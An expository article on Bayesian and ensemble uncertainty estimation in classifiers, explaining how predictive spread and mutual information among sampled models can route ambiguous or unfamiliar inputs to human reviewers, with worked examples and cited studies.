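# Using disagreement between sampled models to flag ambiguous inputs for human review

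## How one classifier becomes many sampled models

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into a fixed set of classes. Engineers usually build one by machine learning. A training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs fit examples that people have labelled. Ordinary training produces one setting of the parameters, and so one model. An engineer can also produce many models that fit the examples about equally well and run them all on each new input. When the models assign very different class probabilities to an input, the system can leave the decision to a person.

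A post office machine might use a classifier to tell a handwritten 1 from a handwritten 7. For each image, the classifier computes a logit, the log-odds of the class "7", and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a probability. Logits of −2, 0 and 2 become probabilities of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. (With more than two classes, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.) The machine then picks the class with the highest probability, which is the best rule when every kind of mistake is equally bad, as Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues note in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020). The class boundary consists of the images to which the classifier gives both classes equal probability.

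Where that boundary lies depends on the parameters, and the training examples rarely determine them uniquely. Suppose the classifier measured only the length of the horizontal bar at the top of the digit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The longest bar on any labelled 1 measures 0.4, and the shortest on any labelled 7 measures 0.6. A threshold of 0.45 fits the examples perfectly, and so does a threshold of 0.55. The two rules disagree only on digits with bars between 0.45 and 0.55, where there are no examples. A neural network has millions of parameters instead of one threshold, so far more models can fit the same examples and still disagree elsewhere. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the general point that training finds the model with the lowest error on the available data, which will normally differ from the model with the lowest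 error on all the inputs the classifier might receive.

### The posterior, the predictive mean and the predictive spread

Bayesian statistics keeps all the plausible settings and weights them. Write θ for the full set of parameters and D for the training data. Before seeing any data, the modeller chooses a prior, p(θ), which gives each setting some initial probability. Bayes' rule then yields the posterior, the probability distribution over the parameters once the training data have been taken into account:

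p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

The term p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed labels under the setting θ, so it shifts weight toward settings that fit the data well. In the post-office example, with a flat prior, the posterior is spread evenly over thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 and is zero elsewhere.

A sampled model is one full set of parameters drawn from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and used as a classifier. With S sampled models, whose parameters are θₛ for s = 1 to S, two numbers summarise what happens to an input x. The predictive mean is the average of the probabilities that the models give to a class k:

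m(x) = (1/S) Σₛ p(k | x, θₛ)

The predictive spread is the standard deviation of the same probabilities:

sd(x) = √[ (1/S) Σₛ ( p(k | x, θₛ) − m(x) )² ]

With many classes, Brosse and colleagues compute the spread for the class with the highest predictive mean. In one example, they use a network trained on small photographs in 100 classes. For a picture of a chimpanzee, which the network classified correctly, the sampled models' highest probabilities clustered tightly around an average of 0.9999. For a picture of a seal, which it misclassified as a worm, the average was still high at 0.90, but the values varied widely.

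The difference between the two numbers is easiest to see when the means are equal. Suppose five sampled models give two images, A and B, the following probabilities of being a "7".

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Predictive mean | Predictive spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | about 0.01 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.38 |

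For A, the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.001; dividing by five and taking the square root gives 0.014. For B, they add up to 0.725, which gives 0.38, not far below 0.5, the largest spread possible for a probability. A system that kept only the average would treat the two images alike. A system that ran only model 2 would do worse on B, classifying it as a 7 with 95% confidence, although model 1 fits the same training data and gives that label a probability of 5%.

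Many researchers also measure disagreement with mutual information, which is the entropy of the predictive mean minus the average entropy of the sampled models' own predictions. Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. It is one bit for an even chance between two classes and zero for certainty. For both images, the predictive mean has an entropy of one bit. Each model is almost as undecided about A as the predictive mean is, so the mutual information is under 0.001 bits. Most of the models are individually confident about B, and the mutual information is about 0.50 bits. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed why mutual information and the predictive spread tend to move together: the variance of the sampled probabilities, which is the square of the predictive spread, is the leading term in a series expansion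 of mutual information. For image B, that term accounts for about 0.42 of the 0.50 bits.

### Drawing the samples

The posterior can be computed exactly for a threshold on one measurement, but not for a large network, because the term p(D) requires a sum over every possible setting of the parameters. Practitioners therefore draw samples without computing the full posterior, or they replace it with a distribution that is easier to sample from. These methods differ in how well they cover the plausible models.

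Markov chain methods take a random walk through the parameter settings. The rules of the walk ensure that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and they need only the product p(D | θ) · p(θ), so the troublesome denominator drops out. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned ordinary network training into such a walk by adding noise. At step t, pick a small random batch of n examples out of the N available. Work out the direction in which the parameters must move to make the batch's labels more probable, scale it up by N/n so that it represents the whole data set, and add the corresponding direction for the prior. Move half a step size in the combined direction, then add a random nudge from a bell curve whose variance equals the step size. In symbols, with step size εₜ and batch examples xₜᵢ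 (each an input together with its label):

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (εₜ/2) · [ ∇ log p(θₜ) + (N/n) Σᵢ ∇ log p(xₜᵢ | θₜ) ] + ηₜ, where ηₜ ~ N(0, εₜ)

Without the nudge ηₜ, this is a standard method for finding the single best setting; the nudge keeps the parameters from settling there. The step sizes must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, so that the parameters can reach the plausible region from any starting point. Early on, the randomness from using small batches outweighs the nudges, and the procedure behaves like normal training. As the steps shrink, batch noise fades faster than the nudges, until the nudges dominate and the parameters move around the posterior. The user saves settings only from this later phase, and each saved setting is a sampled model.

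Such methods long required too much computation for neural networks. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for wider use of sampling, reports that sampling now takes roughly as long as the ordinary training that precedes it, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. The networks in typical applications have millions of parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. Prediction is the heavier burden because every new input has to pass through every sampled model, which the paper says can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as using a single network. Brosse and colleagues tested a less demanding variant that trains one network normally, freezes everything except its last layer, and samples only that layer's parameters.

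Variational approximation fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of walking through it. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version in which each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. Every training step draws a random value for each weight from its current bell curve, runs the network with those values, and adjusts the means and standard deviations. The adjustments reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fitted distribution is from the posterior, by balancing fit to the data against closeness to the prior. After training, drawing every weight again from its own curve produces a new sampled model with almost no computation. Because the curves in this version are independent, they can't capture relationships in the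 true posterior, where a change in one weight may be plausible only alongside a change in another.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less work, because it can be used on any network already trained with dropout, without retraining. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each pass to keep the network from fitting the quirks of its training examples. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. They ran the same input through the network many times, with a new random selection of units switched off on each pass, and took the mean and variance of the outputs. Each pass counts as one sampled model. They showed mathematically that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximation to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a kind of probability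 distribution over functions.

Deep ensembles are a stand-in for posterior samples. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks independently, five by default, and averaged their probabilities. The networks had the same design and training data, but different random starting values and example orders were enough to make them differ. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, an older way of creating variety, made the results worse; each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan et al. proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks, and the method does not involve a posterior. According to Sommer and Rügamer, it validly approximates one only in special cases. The formulas for the predictive mean and spread can still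 be applied to the ensemble's members, and many people use them that way.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of difficult input

A predicted probability of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give both answers 50% in each case, but they could look up the word, whereas they can't know the result of the flip until the coin lands. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that would remain however much training data there was. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more relevant data would reduce it. Image A looks like the coin flip, because five plausible models all return something close to 0.50. Image B looks more like the Swahili word, because the models' predictions are far apart and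 more labelled examples of the right sort would rule out some of the models.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information the classifier has. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though people often call it irreducible. A smudged digit in a postcode may be undecidable from its pixels but clear to a clerk who can also read the town's name. A more serious problem is that researchers use the two terms for several distinct mathematical quantities and often switch between them, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) showed. For example, papers commonly present mutual information as the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which unlimited data would remove, when it is only an estimate of that part and can be very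 inaccurate.

An input can also be difficult in itself, either because it is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. An input is ambiguous if even well-informed people can't settle its correct class. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be either a 1 or a 7. An input is unfamiliar if it is unlike the training data, whether or not its correct class is clear to a person. For example, if every 7 in the training set was plain, a 7 with a short bar through its stem, as many Europeans write it, is unfamiliar to the models, even though a postal clerk who has handled foreign mail would read it easily.

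### Query by committee

The idea of acting on disagreement between randomly drawn models goes back to *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which used it to choose training examples. The method draws an even number of models at random from all those consistent with the existing examples. It finds an input that splits this committee evenly between two classes, asks a "teacher" for the correct label, adds the labeled example to the training set and draws a new committee. Even splits are useful because either label eliminates a large share of the remaining models. With a very large committee, that share is exactly half, so the label provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can yield.

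One of the two test problems in "Query by Committee" was the game of high-low, which has the same form as the threshold on the bar of the 7. If the examples arrive at random, fewer and fewer of them land in the shrinking gap where the threshold might still lie, so the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If the committee picks the examples, they always land in the gap and the error falls exponentially. The same contrast appeared in the other test problem, the perceptron, which is a simple linear classifier.

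In that paper, a mathematical function supplied the labels. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) instead considered tasks such as speech recognition, where recordings are cheap but labelling them takes expensive human work. Its method draws two consistent models for each incoming input, discards the input if they agree, and requests a label if they differ. It stops after a long enough run of agreement. Because the inputs come from a real stream, the method also avoids a problem that defeated an earlier attempt to have a program generate its own images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of those images contained no recognisable character.

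Both papers assumed that every input has one right label and that the teacher always supplies it, so no input is ambiguous and disagreement can only mean that there are too few examples. Both also used the person's answer to improve the next classifier. Researchers only later used disagreement to choose who should decide a case, although the idea that a classifier might decline to decide is older than the committee. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace classification with a "reject option" to work from 1970. Gal and Ghahramani connected the two ideas in 2015, when they suggested that a system sorting letters by zip code could pass an input with high model uncertainty "to a human for classification". In 2017, Leibig and colleagues ran a large medical test of this approach using dropout samples.

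## Why predictions spread out near a class boundary

Whether it makes sense to send high-disagreement inputs to a person depends on why the models' predictions spread out. The spread in predicted probabilities depends on how far apart the sampled models' logits are and how steep the sigmoid function is at those logits. The sigmoid is steepest at the class boundary, so a given gap in logits produces the largest gap in probabilities there.

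### From logits to probabilities

Suppose the sampled models' logits for an input have mean μ and standard deviation s, and let p = σ(μ) be the probability that corresponds to the mean logit. The slope of the sigmoid at that point is p(1 − p), as Ting shows in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2026). A model whose logit lies a small distance d above μ therefore gives the class a probability of about p + p(1 − p)d. The same factor applies to every model's distance, and so to the standard deviation:

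sd(x) ≈ p(1 − p) · s

For a fixed s, the approximate spread is largest at p = 0.5, where the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. The factor falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The table compares the approximation with the exact spread for logits that follow a bell curve.

| Probability at the mean logit (p) | Standard deviation of the logits (s) | Approximate spread, p(1 − p)s | Exact spread |
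|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The approximation treats the sigmoid as a straight line, which works only when the logits are close together. The sigmoid flattens on both sides of p = 0.5, so the true spread there is smaller than the formula's 0.75, which is an impossible spread for probabilities. At p = 0.99, the lowest logits fall on the steeper part of the curve, and the true spread is about twice the estimate.

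An input exactly on the boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, can have a smaller spread than an input that looks fairly clear. If the models' logits differ by only 0.1 for the boundary input, its spread is 0.025. An input with p = 0.9 has a spread of about 0.11 if the logits differ by 1. A system that refers the inputs with the highest spread would send the clearer input to a person before the boundary input.

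The predictive mean carries much less information about s. Ting gives a convenient approximation for it:

m(x) ≈ σ( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) )

Disagreement between the models' logits pulls their mean predicted probability towards 0.5. If the mean logit corresponds to a probability of p = 0.9 and the logits have a standard deviation of s = 1, the mean prediction is 0.87. From that mean alone, the input is hard to distinguish from one on which every model returns 0.87. At the boundary the mean logit is zero, so the mean prediction stays at 0.5 whatever s is.

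### Where the sampled boundaries part

The size of s depends on the training data. For a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of an input's features, Ting works it out with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the most probable weights. If x is the list of features and A is the inverse of the bell curve's covariance matrix, then

s² = xᵀA⁻¹x, where A = S₀⁻¹ + Σᵢ yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

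S₀ is the covariance of the prior, and yᵢ is the probability that the most probable weights give to training example i. Each example adds to A, and a larger A makes s smaller.

The factor yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) is the slope of the sigmoid again. A training example with a probability of 0.5 constrains the boundary about 25 times as much as one with the same features and a probability of 0.99, because shifting the boundary slightly changes the first prediction but hardly affects the second. Thousands of obvious 1s and 7s can therefore leave the boundary between them poorly determined.

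The sigmoid is steep near a class boundary, which magnifies any disagreement between the sampled models, but labelled examples close to the boundary reduce that disagreement. Predictions therefore spread out most where the boundary runs through a region with few examples.

Ting illustrates this with 2,855 giant stars, each in either the red clump or the red giant branch. Red clump stars have nearly the same luminosity, so astronomers use them to measure distances, and mistaking a red giant branch star for one of them gives a wrong distance. The classifier uses only a star's temperature and surface gravity. After training on 2,284 of the stars, it classified 96% of the other 571 correctly.

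With two measurements, each sampled model's class boundary is a straight line on a chart of temperature against gravity. Ting drew 20 models from the approximate posterior and plotted their lines. The lines nearly coincide at intermediate temperatures, because the training set has many stars near the boundary there. They fan out at the hottest and coolest temperatures, where there are few stars, so some models classify a star between the lines as red clump and others classify it as red giant branch.

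Ting then drew 1,000 models and mapped the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of their probabilities. The interval was widest near the two ends of the boundary and narrow far from it. For example, a star of average temperature and gravity has a logit of 2.16 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Its probability of being a red clump star is 0.90, and the formula above gives a predictive spread of only about 0.01. By Ting's approximation, averaging over the posterior changed the probability by less than 0.01 anywhere on the map, so a map of the predictive mean would barely have shown where the sampled boundaries diverge.

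The logit of a neural network is not a weighted sum of the input's features, but a similar formula applies to small changes in its parameters. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2021), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, replaced the network near its trained parameters θ* with a straight-line approximation:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

Here f is the logit and J(x) contains its derivatives with respect to each parameter. If the posterior is approximately Gaussian with covariance Σ, then s² = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. This formula treats the logit as linear in the parameters but not in the inputs, so the class boundary can still curve through input space. The approximation holds only near one trained network, so it does not describe a deep ensemble whose members have very different parameters. The first formula, p(1 − p)s, still applies to such an ensemble because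 it requires only the members' logits.

### How large the spread can get

A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, splits the uncertainty about a two-class label into two parts. Let Y be 1 if the label is "7" and 0 if it is "1". Choose one of the sampled models at random, then draw the label with the probability that this model gives. The overall chance of a 7 is the predictive mean m, so the variance of Y is m(1 − m). It divides as follows:

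m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

where p is now the probability from an individual model. The proof takes one line: the first term on the right is m minus the average of p², the second is the average of p² minus m², and they add up to m − m².

Images A and B from the earlier table both have a predictive mean of 0.50 and so a total variance of 0.25. For A, the models' own uncertainty accounts for 0.2498 and their disagreement for 0.0002. For B, the figures are 0.105 and 0.145.

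Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used this split for networks that predict a number instead of a class. They treated the average variance within the models as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance between the models as epistemic uncertainty. They also suggested taking square roots to return to the original units, just as the predictive spread is the square root of the variance of p. These labels need some care because the first term is only an average of the models' own estimates. If all the models wrongly give a clear digit even odds between two classes, the formula will count their mistake as aleatoric uncertainty.

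Because the average of p(1 − p) cannot be negative, the variance of p cannot exceed m(1 − m), and therefore

sd(x) ≤ √[ m(1 − m) ]

The limit on the spread is 0.5 when the predictive mean is 0.5, 0.3 when it is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.99. The spread reaches this limit only if every sampled model gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, as the threshold classifier from the first section does with each of its plausible thresholds. These thresholds lie evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. A digit whose top bar measures 0.5 is a 7 under half of them and a 1 under the other half, so its spread is 0.5. If the bar measures 0.42, only a tenth of the thresholds make the digit a 7, and the spread is 0.3.

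A spread close to 0.5 therefore means that nearly all the models are confident, with a substantial share predicting each class. It can't occur when all the models give probabilities near 0.5. Even probabilities scattered evenly between 0 and 1 would have a spread of only 0.29. For a spread of 0.45, the predictive mean must lie between about 0.28 and 0.72, and the average of p(1 − p) can be at most 0.0475, the value for a model that is 95% confident.

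### Mutual information weighs disagreement differently

The series expansion of mutual information starts with the variance, but the weight on the variance depends on which function one expands. Smith and Gal expanded the logarithm, which gives the variances of all the classes equal weight. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expanded the entropy itself around the predictive mean, which gives

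mutual information ≈ ½ Σₖ variance of pₖ / mₖ

where pₖ is a model's probability for class k and mₖ is the predictive mean for that class. (The result is in nats; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.) With two classes, both probabilities have the same variance, and 1/m + 1/(1 − m) equals 1/[m(1 − m)], so the sum simplifies to

mutual information ≈ variance of p / [ 2m(1 − m) ]

The two expansions give the same result at m = 0.5 and differ elsewhere. The label's total variance is m(1 − m), so by the law of total variance, mutual information in the second expansion is roughly half the fraction of this variance due to disagreement between the models. The predictive spread measures the absolute amount of disagreement.

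As a result, the two measures can rank inputs differently. Suppose half of the sampled models give a digit a 40% probability of being a 7 and half give it 60%. The spread is 0.10 and the mutual information is 0.029 bits. For another digit, half of the models give 1% and half give 13%. The spread is smaller, at 0.06, but the mutual information is larger, at 0.047 bits. If the system can refer only one of them for human review, it would refer the first digit if it ranks by spread and the second if it ranks by mutual information.

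The formula for the logits leads to the same conclusion. If the disagreement between the logits, s, is small, the spread is about p(1 − p)s and mutual information is about p(1 − p)s²/2. Doubling s therefore doubles the spread but quadruples the mutual information. As a result, ranking by mutual information puts more weight on poorly understood inputs, and less on inputs near the boundary, than ranking by spread does. Neither ranking suits every purpose. The difference between 1% and 13% matters a great deal if the class is a dangerous disease, but very little if the system will choose the other class in both cases and mistakes do little harm.

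The variance formula is an approximation, and it is least accurate when the models disagree most. Toure and Stephens propose a check based on the next term in the series, which depends on how lopsided the sampled probabilities are. For each class, they divide the absolute value of the third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean) by three times the product of the mean and the variance. As a practical limit, they consider the approximation unreliable for a class when this ratio exceeds 0.3.

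The check can miss the variance formula's error when the models disagree symmetrically. The five probabilities for image B are symmetric around 0.50, so their third moment is zero and the check does not flag them, even though the formula underestimates the mutual information by 16%. Mutual information is easy to compute directly from the sampled probabilities, so the formula is more useful for explaining the measure than for replacing it.

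### More than two classes

With three or more classes, each class has its own predictive spread, and a system needs some way to combine them. The simplest is to use only the spread of the class with the highest predictive mean, as Brosse and colleagues did, but this can hide disagreement about the other classes. Suppose half of the models split their probability equally between "7" and "1", and the other half split it equally between "7" and "9". Every model gives "7" a probability of 0.5, so the spread for "7" is zero, but the spreads for "1" and "9" are each 0.25.

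In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) turn the problem into a yes-or-no question for each class, such as "is this a 7 or not?" They use the law of total variance to split the uncertainty for each class into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and they can sum each part across classes to get a single figure. In the example with three digits, the summed variance between the models is 0 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. The separate figures can also show where more labelled examples would help. For one cancer patient's scan, the models disagreed about lung cancer and lymphoma but hardly at all about melanoma, so Sale and colleagues suggested that an expert could label more examples of only the first two.

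One study found little difference between summed variance and mutual information in detecting images unlike the training data. Detection was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ensembles of five networks trained on pictures of clothing, summed variance scored 0.882 at detecting handwritten digits, and mutual information scored 0.895. With networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the scores for detecting pictures of house numbers were 0.761 and 0.760.

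Boundary suppression can matter more for rare classes. Toure and Stephens use this term for the limit that a low predictive mean puts on variance. A class with a mean of 0.01, for example, can't have a variance above about 0.01, however much the models' logits differ. Dividing the variance by the mean corrects for this, and they recommend using the result for each class separately when some mistakes are much worse than others, as in grading eye disease.

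The two formulas reflect a disagreement about whether a measure of epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when all the sampled probabilities shift by the same amount. Sale and colleagues think it should, because the models are still as far apart as before. Variance meets this condition, but mutual information does not. Toure and Stephens deliberately drop the condition, because a measure that ignores the mean can't treat a gap near zero as more important than an equal gap near 0.5.

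### What the variance reveals about error

The summed variance also has an exact connection to how accurate the models are. The Brier score measures the error of a probabilistic prediction: for each class, subtract 1 from the probability if the class is correct and 0 if it is not, square the result, and add up the squares. Lower scores are better. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, set out the identity for a deep ensemble:

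average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the averaged prediction = Σₖ variance of pₖ

For any fixed number y, the average squared distance from the members' probabilities to y equals the squared distance from their mean to y plus their variance. Setting y to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then summing over the classes, shows that the members' average squared error exceeds the squared error of their mean prediction by their total variance. This difference is the gain from averaging. The variance does not depend on y, so the gain is the same whichever class is correct and can be calculated before the label is known.

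For image B, the members have an average Brier score of 0.79, and the averaged prediction scores 0.50. The gain of 0.29 is twice the variance of 0.145 because there are two classes. For image A, the gain is only 0.0004, although the averaged prediction also scores 0.50. The identity gives the improvement from averaging over a member chosen at random, but not the error that remains.

Comparing an ensemble with its average member also doesn't show whether one particular member does better than the ensemble. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks on climate simulations to forecast El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cool counterpart, La Niña, up to 24 months ahead. For forecasts within three months, the best single network had a better Brier score than the ensemble until the researchers recalibrated the probabilities.

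They also ran the ensembles on simulations of a warming climate. The networks' errors and their disagreement both rose during the twenty-first century, so disagreement was a useful warning that conditions had moved away from the training data. But it was a poor guide to the size of the errors, because it grew most for the shortest-range forecasts, while the relative increase in error was larger for forecasts about five to ten months ahead.

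## Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs are different

In the climate forecasts, disagreement between the networks was a sign of unfamiliar conditions. A system that refers ambiguous inputs to people needs disagreement to be a sign of ambiguity. The argument that it is one has three steps:

1. Ambiguous inputs lie near the class boundary.
2. Sampled models disagree near the class boundary.
3. Therefore, disagreement between sampled models flags ambiguous inputs.

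Both premises hold for some inputs and fail for others. A classifier's boundary may not fall where people disagree, and models that have seen enough examples near the boundary agree on inputs there. Even if every ambiguous input made the models disagree, many of the inputs they disagree about could be clear to a person, because unfamiliar inputs also make models disagree.

### Where people are divided

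The position of the class boundary depends on the training labels, which usually don't record people's doubts. If six people out of ten read a digit as a 7, it normally enters the training set as a 7, just like a digit on which all ten agree, so its label doesn't indicate that the boundary should be nearby.

*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) tests whether 29 language models disagree with each other on the same inputs that divide people. Both people and models labelled pairs of sentences by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or leaves it open. The paper measures disagreement on each pair as the share who did not choose the most popular label, calculated separately for people and models. It then computes the rank correlation between the two shares, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if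 the orders are unrelated.

For a group of small models trained on the same data, the correlation was 0.22 on sentence pairs from the SNLI collection and −0.005 on pairs from the MNLI collection. For a group of models with about a billion parameters each, trained on different portions of the data, it was 0.18 on SNLI and 0.11 on MNLI. This measure is cruder than the predictive spread because it counts only each model's top choice and ignores its probabilities. But the average entropy of the small models' predictions, which uses the probabilities, also had no relation to human disagreement on MNLI, although its correlation on SNLI was 0.35.

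Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, found similarly weak links in three tasks where people often differ: naming the emotion in a text, judging whether a film review is positive, and recognising hate speech. The correlation between the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction and the entropy of the annotators' votes was about 0.22 for emotions, 0.21 for film reviews, and much lower for hate speech. The ensemble's entropy combines each model's own uncertainty with the disagreement between models, but variance detected ambiguous texts about equally well.

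The emotion classifier had learned something about which classes people mix up. It most often confused "neutral" and "approval", which was also the pair that most often split the annotators. It was much worse at identifying which texts they would disagree on. Some of this weakness may be due to how ambiguity was measured, since each text had only about three to six annotators. If 70% of people would give a text one label and 30% another, three annotators would still all agree 37% of the time, and the text would look unambiguous.

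### Agreement on even odds

The second premise fails when the models have plenty of data. Suppose many people write a digit whose shape is halfway between a 1 and a 7, and half of them mean each. Simplify the classifier to a single parameter, the probability that this shape is a 7, and start with a flat prior. After n labelled examples, half of them 1s and half 7s, the predictive spread is

sd = 1 / (2√(n + 3))

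With no examples, the spread is 0.29. It falls to 0.14 after 10 examples, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000, while the predictive mean stays at 0.5. A system that refers inputs with a spread above 0.1 would stop referring this shape after 22 examples, although clerks would find it just as hard to read. In the earlier formula, p(1 − p)s, the boundary factor p(1 − p) stays at its maximum while s shrinks towards zero.

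Smith and Gal produced both ambiguous and unfamiliar digits by blending pairs of digits in two ways. First, they averaged the two images pixel by pixel, which gives something like a double exposure. Second, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list. Rebuilding an image from the average of two lists gives a single digit with an intermediate shape. They then classified the blends with models sampled by Monte Carlo dropout.

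The entropy of the predictive mean rose along both kinds of blend wherever the class became unclear. Mutual information peaked partway through the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder's blends. Smith and Gal's explanation is that the autoencoder's blends resemble digits in the training data, even when their class is ambiguous, whereas the pixel blends do not. When they made halfway blends from 3,000 randomly chosen digits of different classes, again only mutual information distinguished the two kinds. A digit between a 1 and a 7 should therefore have high entropy and low mutual information. Since the predictive spread tends to move with mutual information, a spread threshold can miss such a digit.

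Ambiguous-MNIST is a collection of such images, based on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues describe how they made it in *Synthesizing an ambiguous version of MNIST step-by-step*. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST, mixed the compressed versions of two to four digits from different classes in random proportions, and rebuilt an image from each mixture. Five small networks trained on ordinary MNIST then classified these images. The team kept an image only if the networks' mutual information was at most 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) and the entropy of their average prediction was above 0.05 nats. They wanted images that a person would recognise as a digit without being sure which one.

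The limit on mutual information also limits the predictive spread. Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the models' predictions from their mean. By Pinsker's inequality, each model's divergence is at least twice the squared difference between its probability for any one class and the mean probability for that class. Since mutual information is at most 0.05, the variance for a class is at most 0.05/2, and the spread is at most 0.16. Image B from the first section had a spread of 0.38. A system that used the same five networks and referred inputs with a spread above 0.16 would refer none of the images in the collection.

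Other networks might disagree more about these images, because the selection guarantees agreement only among the original five. The collection also uses the networks' entropy to identify ambiguity, without any human votes, and its lower limit is low enough to include a prediction of 99% for one digit and 1% for another, which has an entropy of 0.056 nats. Ambiguous-MNIST shows that networks can agree about images they can't classify with confidence, but not how often this happens with images that people find ambiguous in practice.

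### Clear inputs that divide the models

Models can disagree about an input because it is unfamiliar, even when it isn't ambiguous. For example, models trained only on plain 7s may disagree about a 7 with a bar through it, but a clerk can read it at a glance.

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained five networks to sort photographs of faces into eight emotions. They also gave the networks 176 images that most annotators had marked as not showing a face. The networks' average mutual information was 0.104 on the ordinary test images and 0.232 on these. Mutual information scored 0.754 at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks disagreed about which emotion the 176 images showed, when the right response was that they showed no face.

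The same study provides the best evidence for the three-step argument. Ten people had voted on the emotion in each photograph. Each of the five networks started from the same pretrained image model and continued training with a different random seed and order of examples. They learned only from the majority label, so they had no direct information about how divided the voters were. For 3,563 test images, Inoshita and Ueno measured human disagreement as one minus the share of votes for the most popular emotion and compared it with two quantities calculated from the networks.

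Mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.586 with human disagreement, so the networks tended to disagree more on photographs that people disagreed about, even though neither premise is true in general. The correlation is much stronger than in the studies of text, perhaps partly because ten votes measure human disagreement more reliably than three. The average entropy of the individual networks had a higher correlation, 0.657, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. If the only aim is to find ambiguous faces, average entropy is a better guide than disagreement between the networks.

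### Separating ambiguous faces from corrupted ones

Inoshita and Ueno wanted to treat ambiguous and unfamiliar photographs differently, so they combined the two measures in a rule with three outcomes.

| Mutual information | Average entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above its threshold | Any value | Reject: send the image to a person as unlike the training data |
| Below its threshold | Above its threshold | Defer: report the expression as ambiguous |
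| Below its threshold | Below its threshold | Accept: return the most likely emotion |

Here the "reject" outcome hands the decision to a person, although "defer" often has that meaning elsewhere. The rule checks mutual information first, so a face that scores high on both measures also goes to a person.

Inoshita and Ueno created unfamiliar images by corrupting the test photographs in eleven ways, including noise, blur and a patch over the centre, at five levels of severity. For five main types of corruption at the highest level, mutual information scored 0.699 on average at telling corrupted images from clean ones, compared with 0.663 for a single network's confidence. Mutual information was most useful for noisy and coarsely pixelated images. The single network's confidence worked better for faces with a patch over the centre, and mutual information was close to guessing for slightly warped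 faces.
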